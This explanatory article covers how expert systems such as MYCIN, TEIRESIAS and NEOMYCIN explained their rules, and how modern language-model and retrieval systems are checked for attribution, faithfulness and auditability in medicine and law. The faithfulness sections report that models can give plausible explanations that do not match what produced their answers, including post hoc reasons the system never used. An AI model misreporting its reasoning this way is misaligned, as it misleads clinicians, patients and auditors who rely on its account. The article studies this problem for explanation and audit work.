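# Explaining and auditing expert systems and question-answering AI in medicine, law and other high-stakes fields

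## What there is to explain and to audit in an AI adviser

Since the 1970s, programmers have built software that advises professionals on questions such as which organism caused an infection, whether a statute covers a claim, or how much of a drug to give. Some of these programs are expert systems, which apply knowledge collected from human experts, usually as if-then rules. Others are question-answering systems, which take a question in ordinary language and return an answer rather than a list of documents, as a search engine would. Doctors and lawyers are generally accountable for how they use the advice, so they want the reasons for it. An explanation gives them the reasons in a particular case. An audit checks how the system works and how well it performs, and is done by someone other than the system's user or builder.

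### Expert systems

An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the program that applies it. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the parts of such a system using the example of MYCIN, which advises on infections. The knowledge base holds general facts about the field and rules from experts, many of which hold only with some degree of certainty. A rule interpreter tries the rules one after another and carries out their conclusions. The system also stores facts about the current patient, including those the user has entered and those inferred from the rules so far.

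Each rule in this design is a piece of data, so the program can print it. In conventional software, the same medical knowledge would be written into procedures that only a programmer could read. Scott and colleagues thought that printing the rules in English could serve as an explanation if the rules were clear enough. They also wanted users to be able to ask why the program had not reached a different decision or had ignored a piece of information.

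Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, distinguish three things that such a system can explain. The first is the evidence, which the system explains by finding the disease that would account for the symptoms and test results. The second is the knowledge base, which an expert may want to check for mistakes. The third is the reasoning that led from the evidence to the conclusion, including what the system would have concluded from different findings. Under their definition of explaining, the receiver has to understand the explanation, learn something from it and find that it meets their expectations.

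### Question-answering systems

Question-answering programs are older than expert systems. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace them to BASEBALL, a 1961 program with a table of game results. Given "Where did the Red Sox play on July 7", it used hand-written language rules to turn the question into a form with one blank (place unknown, team Red Sox, month July, day 7), then looked for a matching row in the table. Anyone who doubted the answer could inspect the form and the row.

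Other systems drew answers from ordinary text. In 1964, Protosynthex searched for sentences that shared words with the question, ranked them by a weighted count of the overlap, and then compared grammatical structure, so that "What do worms eat?" matched "Worms eat grass" and not "Birds eat worms". The growth of the web in the 1990s favoured this approach, and in 1999 the US government-sponsored TREC evaluations added a question-answering contest. By 2011, when IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the leading systems scored candidate answers on many measured features. People could still inspect a passage and a set of scores, though the scores needed interpreting.

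A large language model can answer a question without a table or a search, using facts that training on a very large body of text has encoded in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The user therefore has no table row or source sentence to inspect. Jurafsky and Martin list the practical drawbacks: such a model can state false claims as confidently as true ones, it lacks private material such as a hospital's records, and its knowledge stops at the date of its training.

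Retrieval-augmented generation is a common remedy. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the name for a system that joined a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. In its basic form, a search component fetches the passages most relevant to the user's question from a chosen collection, and the model generates an answer from an input containing both the question and the passages. If q is the question, R(q) the passages and x₁ … xₙ the words of the answer, the probability of the answer is the product of the terms p(xᵢ | R(q), q, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). Each word depends on the passages, the question and the words before it, and also on the model's parameters, which still hold what the model learned in training. The system can attach a citation to each statement, and the user can open the cited passage. But the citation does not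 establish that the statement came from that passage, or even that the two agree.

### Why the reasons matter when the stakes are high

A music recommender whose choices can't be explained does little harm, because the listener can tell within a minute whether a choice was good. Medicine and law differ from music recommendation in who is responsible for a mistake and in how hard the mistake is to notice.

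The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the bodies that license and discipline American physicians. Its policy *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes the physician ultimately responsible for the use of AI in a patient's care. Physicians should be ready to give a rationale for following a recommendation, and should document why if they depart from it. A physician who merely carries out a recommendation may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. FSMB expects the physician to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the output came about, but not a step-by-step account, and it does not forbid algorithms too complex for anyone to follow. Similarly, the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, as quoted by Best Lawyers, makes the lawyer "fully responsible for the work on behalf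 of the client", whether the draft came from a machine or a junior colleague.

American device law also assumes a professional who checks the reasons. A 2016 statute exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets the exemption. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one condition is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation.

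This picture of a responsible human in the middle has limits. FSMB (2026) has set up a working group on AI in medical practice, with particular emphasis on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision. Where no physician reads the explanation before treatment begins, someone has to check the tool before it goes into use or review its record afterwards.

The other difficulty is that users may learn late, or never, whether the advice was right. If a patient dies after a low dose of an antibiotic, the dose may have been too low, or the infection may have been too advanced for any dose to work, and nobody can observe what a higher dose would have done. If the patient recovers, the low dose may have been right, or merely harmless. A precedent that a lawyer's research tool missed may be found on appeal, or the case may settle before anyone notices the omission.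 Professionals who cannot check an answer against its outcome check the grounds for it instead. Their aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Lacave and Díez give the same motive for explanation in expert systems, arguing that without it users could not reject a wrong recommendation and would hesitate to accept a right one.

### Five questions about one dose

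Take an invented case. An 81-year-old woman is in hospital with a serious infection. The usual dose of a certain antibiotic is 1 gram every 8 hours. The hospital's advisory program recommends 500 milligrams every 12 hours, a third of the usual daily amount. Her doctor, or someone reviewing the program a year later, could ask any of the following:

1. What did the system do?
2. Why is that the right thing to do?
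3. Where did the knowledge come from?
4. Does the explanation match the computation?
5. Would the system give the same answer again?

People tend to run these together under the one word "why", and a good answer to one of them can leave the others untouched.

An account of what an expert system did might read as follows. Yesterday's blood test put the patient's kidney clearance at 24 millilitres a minute. Rule 112 sets the dose at 500 milligrams every 12 hours for any clearance below 30, so the program recommended that dose. This is a trace explanation, an account of the steps a program took, read from its own record of them. It is useful for catching bad inputs. The doctor may notice that the blood test was done before the patient received fluids, and that her kidney function has since improved. But the trace shows only that the program has rule 112, not why the rule is justified.

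Defending the rule requires a justification, an account of why a rule or step is right. Here the justification is that the kidneys remove this drug from the blood, so when they work slowly, the drug builds up over repeated doses until it reaches a toxic level. A doctor who knows this, and not only the rule, may decide to give the first dose in full and reduce the later ones. The program could have applied rule 112 correctly for years without containing any facts about why it works. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, make the same distinction with two questions from banking, "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". A system can predict well from a proxy, a measure that goes along with the real cause, and then a true account of what the system did doesn't explain why the applicant is not credit-worthy.

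The doctor may also want to know who put the figure of 30 into the rule, and on what authority. These are questions about the rule's provenance, or where it came from. W3C's *PROV-Overview* (2013), which introduces a web standard for recording provenance, defines it as information about the "entities, activities, and people" involved in producing something. People can use this information to judge the thing's quality and reliability. For rule 112, it might consist of a pharmacist's name, a date and an edition of the manufacturer's label.

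When a language model writes advice and cites a passage for it, an auditor must also check that the passage supports the advice, because a genuine passage can be cited for a claim it does not back. A passage supports a claim if, read on its own, it establishes the claim. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a test that a person can carry out. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would affirm, at some chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". Suppose the cited passage is "Reduce the dose in patients with severe kidney impairment". The sentence "According to P, the dose is 500 milligrams every 12 hours" then fails the test, although the passage is relevant and the dose may well be correct. A reader can test a fragment such as "every 12 hours" only after expanding it into a full statement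 that includes the drug, the patient and the dose. The test does not check whether the passage is true, so a label that the manufacturer withdrew last year can still support a dose. The paper leaves the quality of the source to separate measures.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the answer. It is a fairly small concern when a program reads its explanation off the same trace that led to the dose, but a large one with a language model. The model may generate "500 milligrams every 12 hours, because kidney clearance is low". If the doctor changes the clearance in the question from 24 to 90, a healthy value, and the model still returns the same dose, low clearance probably did not produce it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that each step in a faithful explanation make a difference to the result,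 that the conclusion depend on the steps, and that no critical cause be left out. The explanation need not report every internal operation. The paper is less clear about whether the explanation must also be sound, meaning that its steps follow proper standards of reasoning. It says soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but then lists it among the jointly necessary conditions. Leaving soundness out is more useful to an auditor, who wants bad reasoning to be reported faithfully.

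Unfaithful explanations do harm mainly because they can be convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how persuasive people find an explanation, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The risk is highest with post hoc explanations, which are produced after the answer by a separate process. Martens and colleagues give the example of a refused loan explained by "employment stability", a factor the lending model never used. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that even a faithful explanation can describe how a system reached a wrong output, which the user may still accept.

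Rule-based systems and language models also differ in repeatability. Given the same facts, rule 112 gives the same dose until somebody edits it, even if that dose is wrong. A system built on a language model usually picks each word partly by chance, according to the probabilities described above, so two runs on the same patient can differ. The answer can also change because the doctor worded the question differently, someone added a document to the search index, or the vendor replaced the model. Sometimes the explanation changes even though the decision stays the same. SHAP, a widely used method that Martens and colleagues mention, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Its approximate form, run twice on one decision with different random starting values, can identify two different sets of important factors.

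### Who asks, and what they need

Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, distinguish six kinds of people who may receive an explanation: the system's creators, its operators, the people who use its output to make decisions, the people those decisions affect, the people whose data trained it, and the people who examine it from outside. Four of these roles recur in medicine and law.

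A doctor at the bedside has a few minutes to make one decision. She needs the AI's inputs and the reason for its advice in a form she can compare with what she sees in the patient. A survey, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), describes people in her position as needing to make informed decisions with appropriate trust.

Rule 112 is of little use to the patient. She may want to know why she is getting less medicine than the woman in the next bed, what the risks are, and how to object. The FSMB policy makes the physician responsible for that conversation, and the physician must be able to explain the diagnosis and treatment options independently of the software before the patient can give valid consent. A client who asks why a lawyer advises settling wants a similar explanation.

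The builder wants all the detail that the other two would find tiresome, because the fault may lie in a single step. Preece and colleagues borrow a distinction from software engineering between verification, which means checking whether one has built the system right, and validation, which means checking whether one has built the right system. They suggest that developers lean towards verification and users towards validation, though they admit this risks overgeneralising.

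No single explanation suits everyone. Detail that helps a developer can overwhelm a patient, and a version simple enough for the patient may not satisfy a regulator. According to earlier work cited by Lacave and Díez, an explanation badly suited to its user may be worse than none. Interests can also conflict. For example, the explanation "with an income above $3,000 you would have received the loan", from Martens and colleagues, helps the applicant but reveals the bank's cut-off.

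For the outside auditor, unlike the other three, single cases are seldom enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to provide assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The definition is meant for companies that build the most advanced AI models, but it fits a hospital's dosing program well enough. Suppose one ward records body weight in pounds and the program reads the number as kilograms. Every trace from that ward would show a weight, a rule and a dose in apparent order, and a busy doctor might approve each one. An auditor with access to the records would find the error in an afternoon by comparing the ward's doses with those in the rest of the hospital.

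Auditors often lack access to the material they need. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work, but that public information rarely contains enough detail for anyone else to do the checking. An auditor therefore needs to be independent of the company and to see material it does not publish. When a medical or legal tool runs on another firm's model, an audit of the tool is, in their view, fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, because a change to the model, the surrounding software or the way people use it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

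## How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW from a record of its rules

MYCIN advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing a serious infection and which antibiotics would cover them, often before the laboratory had identified anything. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s. *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) collects the group's papers and its account of what had and hadn't worked.

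When MYCIN asked a question, a doctor could type WHY, and could then type HOW to ask about the reply. These commands grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had given the program a command that printed, in code, the rule behind the current question. The group then realised that showing a doctor the same rule in English would partly justify the question. Randall Davis replaced the command with WHY, added HOW, and built the record that MYCIN used to answer both.

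### Rules that the program could read

MYCIN's RULE009 identifies a bacterium from its shape and its Gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups. In LISP, MYCIN's programming language, the condition is `($AND (SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG) (SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS))` and the conclusion is `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`. CNTXT stands for the organism, TALLY for how certain the condition is, and 800 for a certainty of .8. In MYCIN's English version, if the organism is Gram-negative and a coccus (a round bacterium), "there is strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*, a genus that includes one cause of meningitis.

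MYCIN executed this code directly and translated the same code into English, so nobody had to keep a separate description up to date. The translation was possible because the rules were built from only about 60 functions, such as SAME and CONCLUDE. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* explains that every function and every medical attribute had a stored phrase containing gaps. The phrase for an organism's identity was "the identity of *", and the program replaced the asterisk with the organism's name. It described evidence as "strongly suggestive" if its numerical strength was .8 or higher, "suggestive" from .4 up to .8, and "weakly suggestive" below .4. An expert who added a rule made of existing functions did not have to write an English version of it.

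The program could also search its rules by their parts. CONCLUDE always lists, in order, the object, the attribute, the value, the belief in the condition and the strength of the rule. To find every rule that could identify *Neisseria*, MYCIN took its list of rules that conclude about identity and kept those with NEISSERIA as the third item.

### From a goal to a question

Every consultation began with RULE092. In effect, if some organism required treatment, this rule had MYCIN list the drugs that might work and choose the best. To apply it, MYCIN had to find out whether any organism required treatment. Under RULE090, that depended on whether the organism was causing significant disease, and under RULE038, an organism was probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. MYCIN had no rule for inferring where a culture had come from, so it asked the doctor.

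This method is called backward chaining. Each unknown condition becomes a goal, the program looks up the rules that draw conclusions about it, and the conditions of those rules become further goals. For laboratory findings, MYCIN asked the doctor first and used its rules only if the doctor didn't know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an organism was a contaminant, it tried its rules first. It abandoned a rule as soon as the certainty of any condition failed to exceed 0.2, which saved some questions. A consultation still usually took around 50 or 60 questions, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the book's closing chapter.

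### What MYCIN looked up for each command

MYCIN stored its goals in a history tree as it worked. The node for each goal held any question MYCIN had asked the doctor, the rules it had tried, and whether each rule had succeeded or why it had failed. If a rule needed a new fact, MYCIN placed the new goal beneath the one that the rule was serving. Scott and colleagues print part of the tree for a patient's ORGANISM-1, as it stood after question 15:

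- **Identity of the organism.** MYCIN asked question 7, then tried rules including RULE009 (failed) and RULE003 (succeeded).
  - **Gram stain.** MYCIN asked question 11. It had no rules for this.
  - **Category,** the family to which the organism belongs. MYCIN used RULE037 (succeeded).
    - **Hospital-acquired or not.** MYCIN asked question 15. It had no rules for this.

In question 15 of the printed session, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the user typed WHY instead of answering. MYCIN displayed RULE037, the rule connecting the node for its current goal, hospital-acquired, to the node above it, category. It listed the conditions already established, that the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen), separately from the one still to be determined. If the patient had *not* caught the infection in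 hospital, there was strong evidence (.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes *E. coli*, so a doctor could see how a "no" would affect the diagnosis before answering.

When the user typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up one level. It needed the category to find the organism's identity through RULE003, which checks which members of the category match the organism in their need for oxygen. Each further WHY moves up another level. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* prints a session in which three consecutive WHYs lead from a detail of how the laboratory prepared a blood culture to the question of which organisms need treatment.

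HOW goes down the tree instead. MYCIN had numbered the statements in its first reply, and statement 1.3 was that the organism was facultative. For HOW 1.3, MYCIN read the node for the organism's need for oxygen, which lies outside the printed part of the tree. The node recorded that RULE027 had given .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic. For HOW 1.1, about the Gram stain, the node held no rules, only question 11, and MYCIN replied "You said so". The trace had then reached the user's own entry, so anyone who doubts the finding has to go back to the laboratory report.

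### How the certainties add up

Most of MYCIN's rules gave evidence rather than proof, so the program attached a certainty factor to each conclusion. This number runs from −1 (false) through 0 (no evidence, or evidence evenly balanced) to 1 (true). When a rule had several conditions, MYCIN took the certainty of the weakest and multiplied it by the rule's factor. If the conditions had certainties of 1.0, .8 and .6 and the rule's factor was .8, the rule contributed .6 × .8 = .48.

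Several rules could support the same conclusion. MYCIN combined two positive certainty factors *a* and *b* as

*a* + *b*(1 − *a*).

The new evidence closes a fraction *b* of the gap between *a* and certainty. The total can't exceed 1, and the order of the rules doesn't affect it.

Scott and colleagues show MYCIN's answer to the question of how it knew that an organism was *E. coli*. The user had suggested *E. coli* at question 9, with a certainty of .3. MYCIN then lists three rules with the running total after each: .47 after RULE021, .55 after RULE084 and .74 after RULE003. It doesn't print what each rule contributed, but the formula allows a reader to work it out, apart from rounding:

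| Evidence | Contribution (*b*) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| User's answer | .30 | .30 |
| RULE021 | .24 | .30 + .24 × .70 = .47 |
| RULE084 | .15 | .47 + .15 × .53 = .55 |
| RULE003 | .42 | .55 + .42 × .45 = .74 |

RULE003 contributed the most to the total of .74. Part of that total came from the user's own guess, so a doctor who took .74 as independent confirmation of the guess would be counting it twice.

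The figure is also not a 74 per cent probability. *Major Lessons from This Work* acknowledges that certainty factors mixed how likely an organism was with how dangerous it would be to leave it untreated, and that the group's attempt to derive them from probability theory was flawed. The formula also treats every piece of evidence as independent. If two rules rested on related findings, the program could count the overlap twice, so the people who wrote the rules had to allow for this when they set the numbers. The group found the totals good enough to sort organisms into strong, middling and weak candidates, but not to rank the organisms within each category.

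### Questions in ordinary English

WHY and HOW covered the line of reasoning in progress. For other questions, MYCIN had a question answerer that matched words. Its dictionary held about 1,400 words and mapped synonyms to a standard term. About 50 patterns sorted questions into types, and each type had its own small program, called a specialist, that specified where to look for the answer. The user had to name a specific item, such as ORGANISM-1, to ask about the current patient rather than the rules in general.

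For example, a user might ask, "When do you decide that an organism is a contaminant?" The opening words match a pattern for questions about rules. The word "contaminant" points strongly to the attribute of that name, so that attribute scores higher than the other candidates. The specialist then lists the ten rules used to decide whether an organism is a contaminant and offers to print any of them.

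Questions about why MYCIN had *not* concluded something took more work to answer, because the program kept no history of rules it had never tried. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus for ORGANISM-1, MYCIN searched its knowledge base for rules that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and worked out what had stopped them. It found one, RULE033, which requires a round organism. MYCIN had never tried this rule because it had already established that ORGANISM-1 was a rod. When the user asked why the organism couldn't be round, MYCIN replied that the rod shape was known with certainty, which excluded all other shapes.

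The method could handle some questions based on a false assumption. A user who asked why MYCIN had not identified an organism as *E. coli*, when it had, was shown how it had reached that conclusion. But the program could not compare two organisms, and it did not keep track of the conversation, so each question had to be complete in itself. The group also found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew.

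### Finding and repairing a faulty rule

A trace can show an expert who disagrees with the program where the reasoning went wrong. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes TEIRESIAS, a program that used MYCIN's record in this way. In his example, MYCIN attributes a blood infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert says that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* are missing.

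TEIRESIAS starts with *Pseudomonas* and finds that RULE184 produced it. The expert accepts the rule but says it should not have applied, because it requires the organism's category to be unknown, and here the category should have been Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then shows the two rules that might have concluded this and marks the condition that failed in each. The expert finds nothing wrong with either rule, so the only remaining explanation is that a rule is missing.

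The expert types the new rule in English. TEIRESIAS mistranslates it, turning each line into two conditions, and the expert corrects the translation. The program also reports that most rules of this kind include a condition about where the organism entered the body, and the expert agrees to add one. TEIRESIAS stores the result as RULE383, prompts the expert for a reason, and runs the case again. The new rule corrects three errors by removing *Pseudomonas* from the results and adding the two missing organisms.

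Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule, and the rerun covered only one patient, so the example shows how the procedure works but not how often it would succeed with faults that arise naturally. The wider aim was to do without programmers as go-betweens. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the group's attempts at this "largely unsuccessful", although it says such tools might be enough in very simple fields.

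TEIRESIAS also recorded who wrote the rule, when, why and for which patient. Auditors need these details because rules change. RULE184, for example, has the same four conditions in Davis's example and in the chapter by Scott and colleagues, but its certainty factor is .3 in one and .1 in the other. An auditor therefore can't tell from the rule number in an old printout which certainty factor was used.

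### A blinded test of the advice

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979, compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

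| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism went uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty average was 55.5 per cent. MYCIN came first, but only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. With only ten cases, that lead is no evidence that MYCIN was better, though the result does suggest that it performed at about the level of the Stanford faculty. The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but used more drugs. They gave two or three drugs in eight cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

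A rating of "unacceptable" could reflect disagreement among experts. For one patient, MYCIN and four of the evaluators chose penicillin alone, while the other four evaluators wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN down. The evaluators saw only prescriptions, so the study tested MYCIN's advice but not its explanations.

Despite this result, MYCIN never entered routine use. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the book, attributes much of this to practical obstacles. Most doctors seemed satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN they would have had to find a terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held, and a session on a busy machine could take 30 minutes to an hour. They also couldn't enter an important fact until the program asked for it. Two of the project's medical experts were leaving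 Stanford, and money for extending the knowledge base was hard to find. Work on the program stopped in late 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made much of its advice out of date. Physicians in a later survey ranked explanation as the most important feature of such a system, but MYCIN's ability to explain itself had not been enough to bring it into routine use.

### One record for the answer and the explanation

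MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW were faithful because the program printed the rules it was running and the entries it had made while running them.

The guarantee covered only what was in the record. In early versions, the programmers had written the choice of drugs as ordinary code rather than as rules, so MYCIN could not explain its prescriptions in the same way as its diagnoses. The specialist routines that answered questions relied on their programmers' understanding of the rule interpreter rather than reading its code, so changing the interpreter without updating the routines could have made some answers wrong. The record also contained no medical justification for the rules.

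A doctor who objected to RULE037 was objecting to a rule that had affected MYCIN's diagnosis. If an expert then changed the rule, MYCIN would use the new version in the next consultation and print it in answer to WHY.

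## Why a trace could not justify a rule, and how later systems recorded the reasons

MYCIN's rules looked like good teaching material because experts had supplied them, the program could print each one in English, and its record showed how they applied to a particular patient. In the late 1970s William Clancey, a member of the Stanford group, built GUIDON, a program that used them to teach medical students. His *Transfer of Rule-Based Expertise Through a Tutorial Dialogue* (1979) describes a tutor that could discuss a case with a student, generate teaching material from the rules and keep a model of what the student knew.

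In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) reports the group's surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. The experts had relied on knowledge that they never put into the rules, so GUIDON could not teach it.

### What the tetracycline rule left out

One of MYCIN's rules told it not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under 8 years old. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he had puzzled over this rule since his first months on the project. He understood all the words but couldn't see why the rule was correct. The reason is partly chemical and partly social. The drug settles in growing bones through a process called chelation, and the child's permanent teeth come in black, which people dislike.

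MYCIN could apply the rule correctly without a record of the reasons behind it, and its answers to WHY could not provide those reasons. Davis, who had built the WHY command, had pointed out this gap.

The omission matters most when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows about the teeth can decide to break the rule, because stained teeth won't kill a child and the infection might. Clancey also describes an outbreak of a fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area. People normally caught it by visiting the San Joaquin Valley, but freak winds had carried the organism to these patients, who hadn't been there. A doctor who understands how the disease spreads can see how they could have caught it, but a program that has only the usual associations has no explanation to adapt to such cases.

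It is less obvious where a justification should stop. The account of tetracycline could go on to the ions involved and then to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches an idea they already accept. Most reasons for withholding an antibiotic involve an unwanted change in the body, such as nausea, diarrhoea or discoloured teeth, and few readers need to be told why such a change is unwanted.

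For rules about diagnosis, the familiar idea is that an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. Clancey wrote a small program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis in these terms. One rule linked alcoholism to *Diplococcus*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the mouth and throat. The program's explanation was that alcoholic patients may breathe secretions from the throat into their lungs, and that their defences against infection are weaker. The reader still had to know that the blood carries the organism from the lungs to the brain's lining.

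### The plan hidden in the order of the rules

Some of what the experts knew was in the rules, but in a form that the program could not explain. MYCIN's RULE543 had four conditions, in this order:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available, meaning that no laboratory result has identified the organism.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is receiving corticosteroids.

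If all four held, there was evidence for *E. coli* (.4) and weaker evidence for two other bacteria. The order of the conditions made no logical difference, but MYCIN checked them from first to last, so it settled whether the patient had meningitis before it considered whether the meningitis was bacterial. This is a sensible plan because it narrows the diagnosis step by step. The rule writers had built it in by starting rule after rule with the same conditions, but MYCIN's explanations could not show a student that it was following a plan.

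MYCIN's alcoholism rule, RULE535, checked that the patient was over 17 just before checking whether the patient was an alcoholic. Reversing these conditions would not have changed the rule's conclusions, but MYCIN would then have asked about alcoholism even when the patient was a toddler. The rule's author used common sense to avoid that question, but recorded it only in the order of the conditions.

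In other places, the order of MYCIN's questions had no medical meaning. When several rules could help to settle a goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which reflected when they had been typed in. In one printed consultation, it asks about neurosurgery, then crowded housing, then alcoholism, and a few questions later about burns. It asked about alcoholism before steroids only because rule 535 comes before rule 543, but a student watching might look for a medical reason. A student who imitated MYCIN would therefore have learned both good habits and accidents of data entry, with no way to tell them apart.

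### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. Strategy is the program's plan for ordering its goals and hypotheses. Structure is the set of classifications the plan relies on, such as the division of meningitis into bacterial and viral, or of causes into common and unusual. Support is the justification for a rule. The support for RULE543 is that steroids weaken the immune response, leaving the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body.

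A rule about white blood cells shows why an explanation needs structure as well as support. If the count was below 2.5 units, MYCIN concluded that *E. coli* and two other bacteria might be causing the infection. Clancey explained the rule by moving from the low count to more general categories, then back to specific bacteria. A low count is a form of immunosuppression, and an immunosuppressed patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. Such patients tend to get infections from bacteria already in the body, including the three in the rule. MYCIN's knowledge base contained none of these intermediate steps and did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

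Clancey and Reed Letsinger (1981) rebuilt the knowledge base as a new system, NEOMYCIN. It kept the strategy separate from the medical knowledge by putting it in meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. MYCIN already had a few of these. One put rules about Enterobacteriaceae ahead of rules about another group of bacteria when the patient had a pelvic abscess. This meta-rule was based on the general principle of considering common causes first, but it mentioned only abscesses and bacteria, so a student would have had to guess the principle.

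NEOMYCIN's meta-rules contained no medical terms. One of them, which came after the meta-rule for common causes, told the program to pursue any unusual causes of a hypothesis. If the current hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, the program looked up "unusual causes" in its classification of diseases, found three groups of bacteria and added them to its list of hypotheses. A low white cell count was relevant to one of these groups, the gram-negative rods, but the program first asked the broader question of whether the patient was a compromised host, as a doctor would.

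Because the plan was now data, the program could print it to give a strategic explanation, which describes why the program pursued its questions and hypotheses in the order it did. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels) distinguishes concrete explanations, which refer to the current patient, from abstract ones, which give a general principle that a student can apply to the next case.

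Even so, part of NEOMYCIN's strategy stayed implicit. Its meta-rules were themselves ordered, and the order of the group that chose the next question was arbitrary because the designers had no theory of what it should be. NEOMYCIN also lacked the support. Clancey compared several expert systems of the period, including his own, and found that none represented the knowledge that justified its rules.

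Clancey had also found that physicians very often couldn't explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. When they did offer reasons, they spoke so slowly and tentatively that he did not think they were reporting steps they had consciously taken. He concluded that the causal knowledge behind a rule might be incomplete, or that the expert might never have learned it. If so, somebody may have to work out the justification from the medical literature, because it is not a more detailed record of how the expert thinks.

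Clancey thought that writing the causes into the rules, so that the program would reason through them, would often make for poor diagnosis. Doctors rarely use the route by which bacteria entered the body as a clue, for example, because they usually work it out after they have the diagnosis. He therefore wanted to keep the experts' shortcuts and store the justification for them alongside. But if the program never uses the stored justification, it can be medically sound without being a faithful account of how the program reached its answer.

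### What the Digitalis Advisor could and could not explain

William Swartout, then at MIT, found a way to use the reasons behind a program's rules. He worked with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that helped doctors set the dose of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. A helpful dose is not far below a poisonous one, and some patients are more sensitive to the drug than others. The program checked for conditions that increase sensitivity and lowered the dose if it found any.

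The Advisor could already translate its code and its record of each session into English. For a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, the trace began with the user reporting the condition. The program then added myxedema to one list, removed it from a second, set "the factor of reduction due to myxedema" to 0.67 and added myxedema to a third list. Only the reduction factor hinted that the patient would get less of the drug. The other three steps were bookkeeping, and nothing in the trace connected the thyroid with the heart.

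*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reports informal trials in which medical students and fellows used the Advisor and asked Swartout questions aloud. Some asked how the program calculated a figure, which a translation of the code could answer. Others asked why it was doing something. When one asked why the program called for a temporary reduction, Swartout replied that the patient was due for surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. He could answer because he knew the medicine. The programmers had needed that knowledge to write the program, but the program could run without it, just as a cook can follow a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

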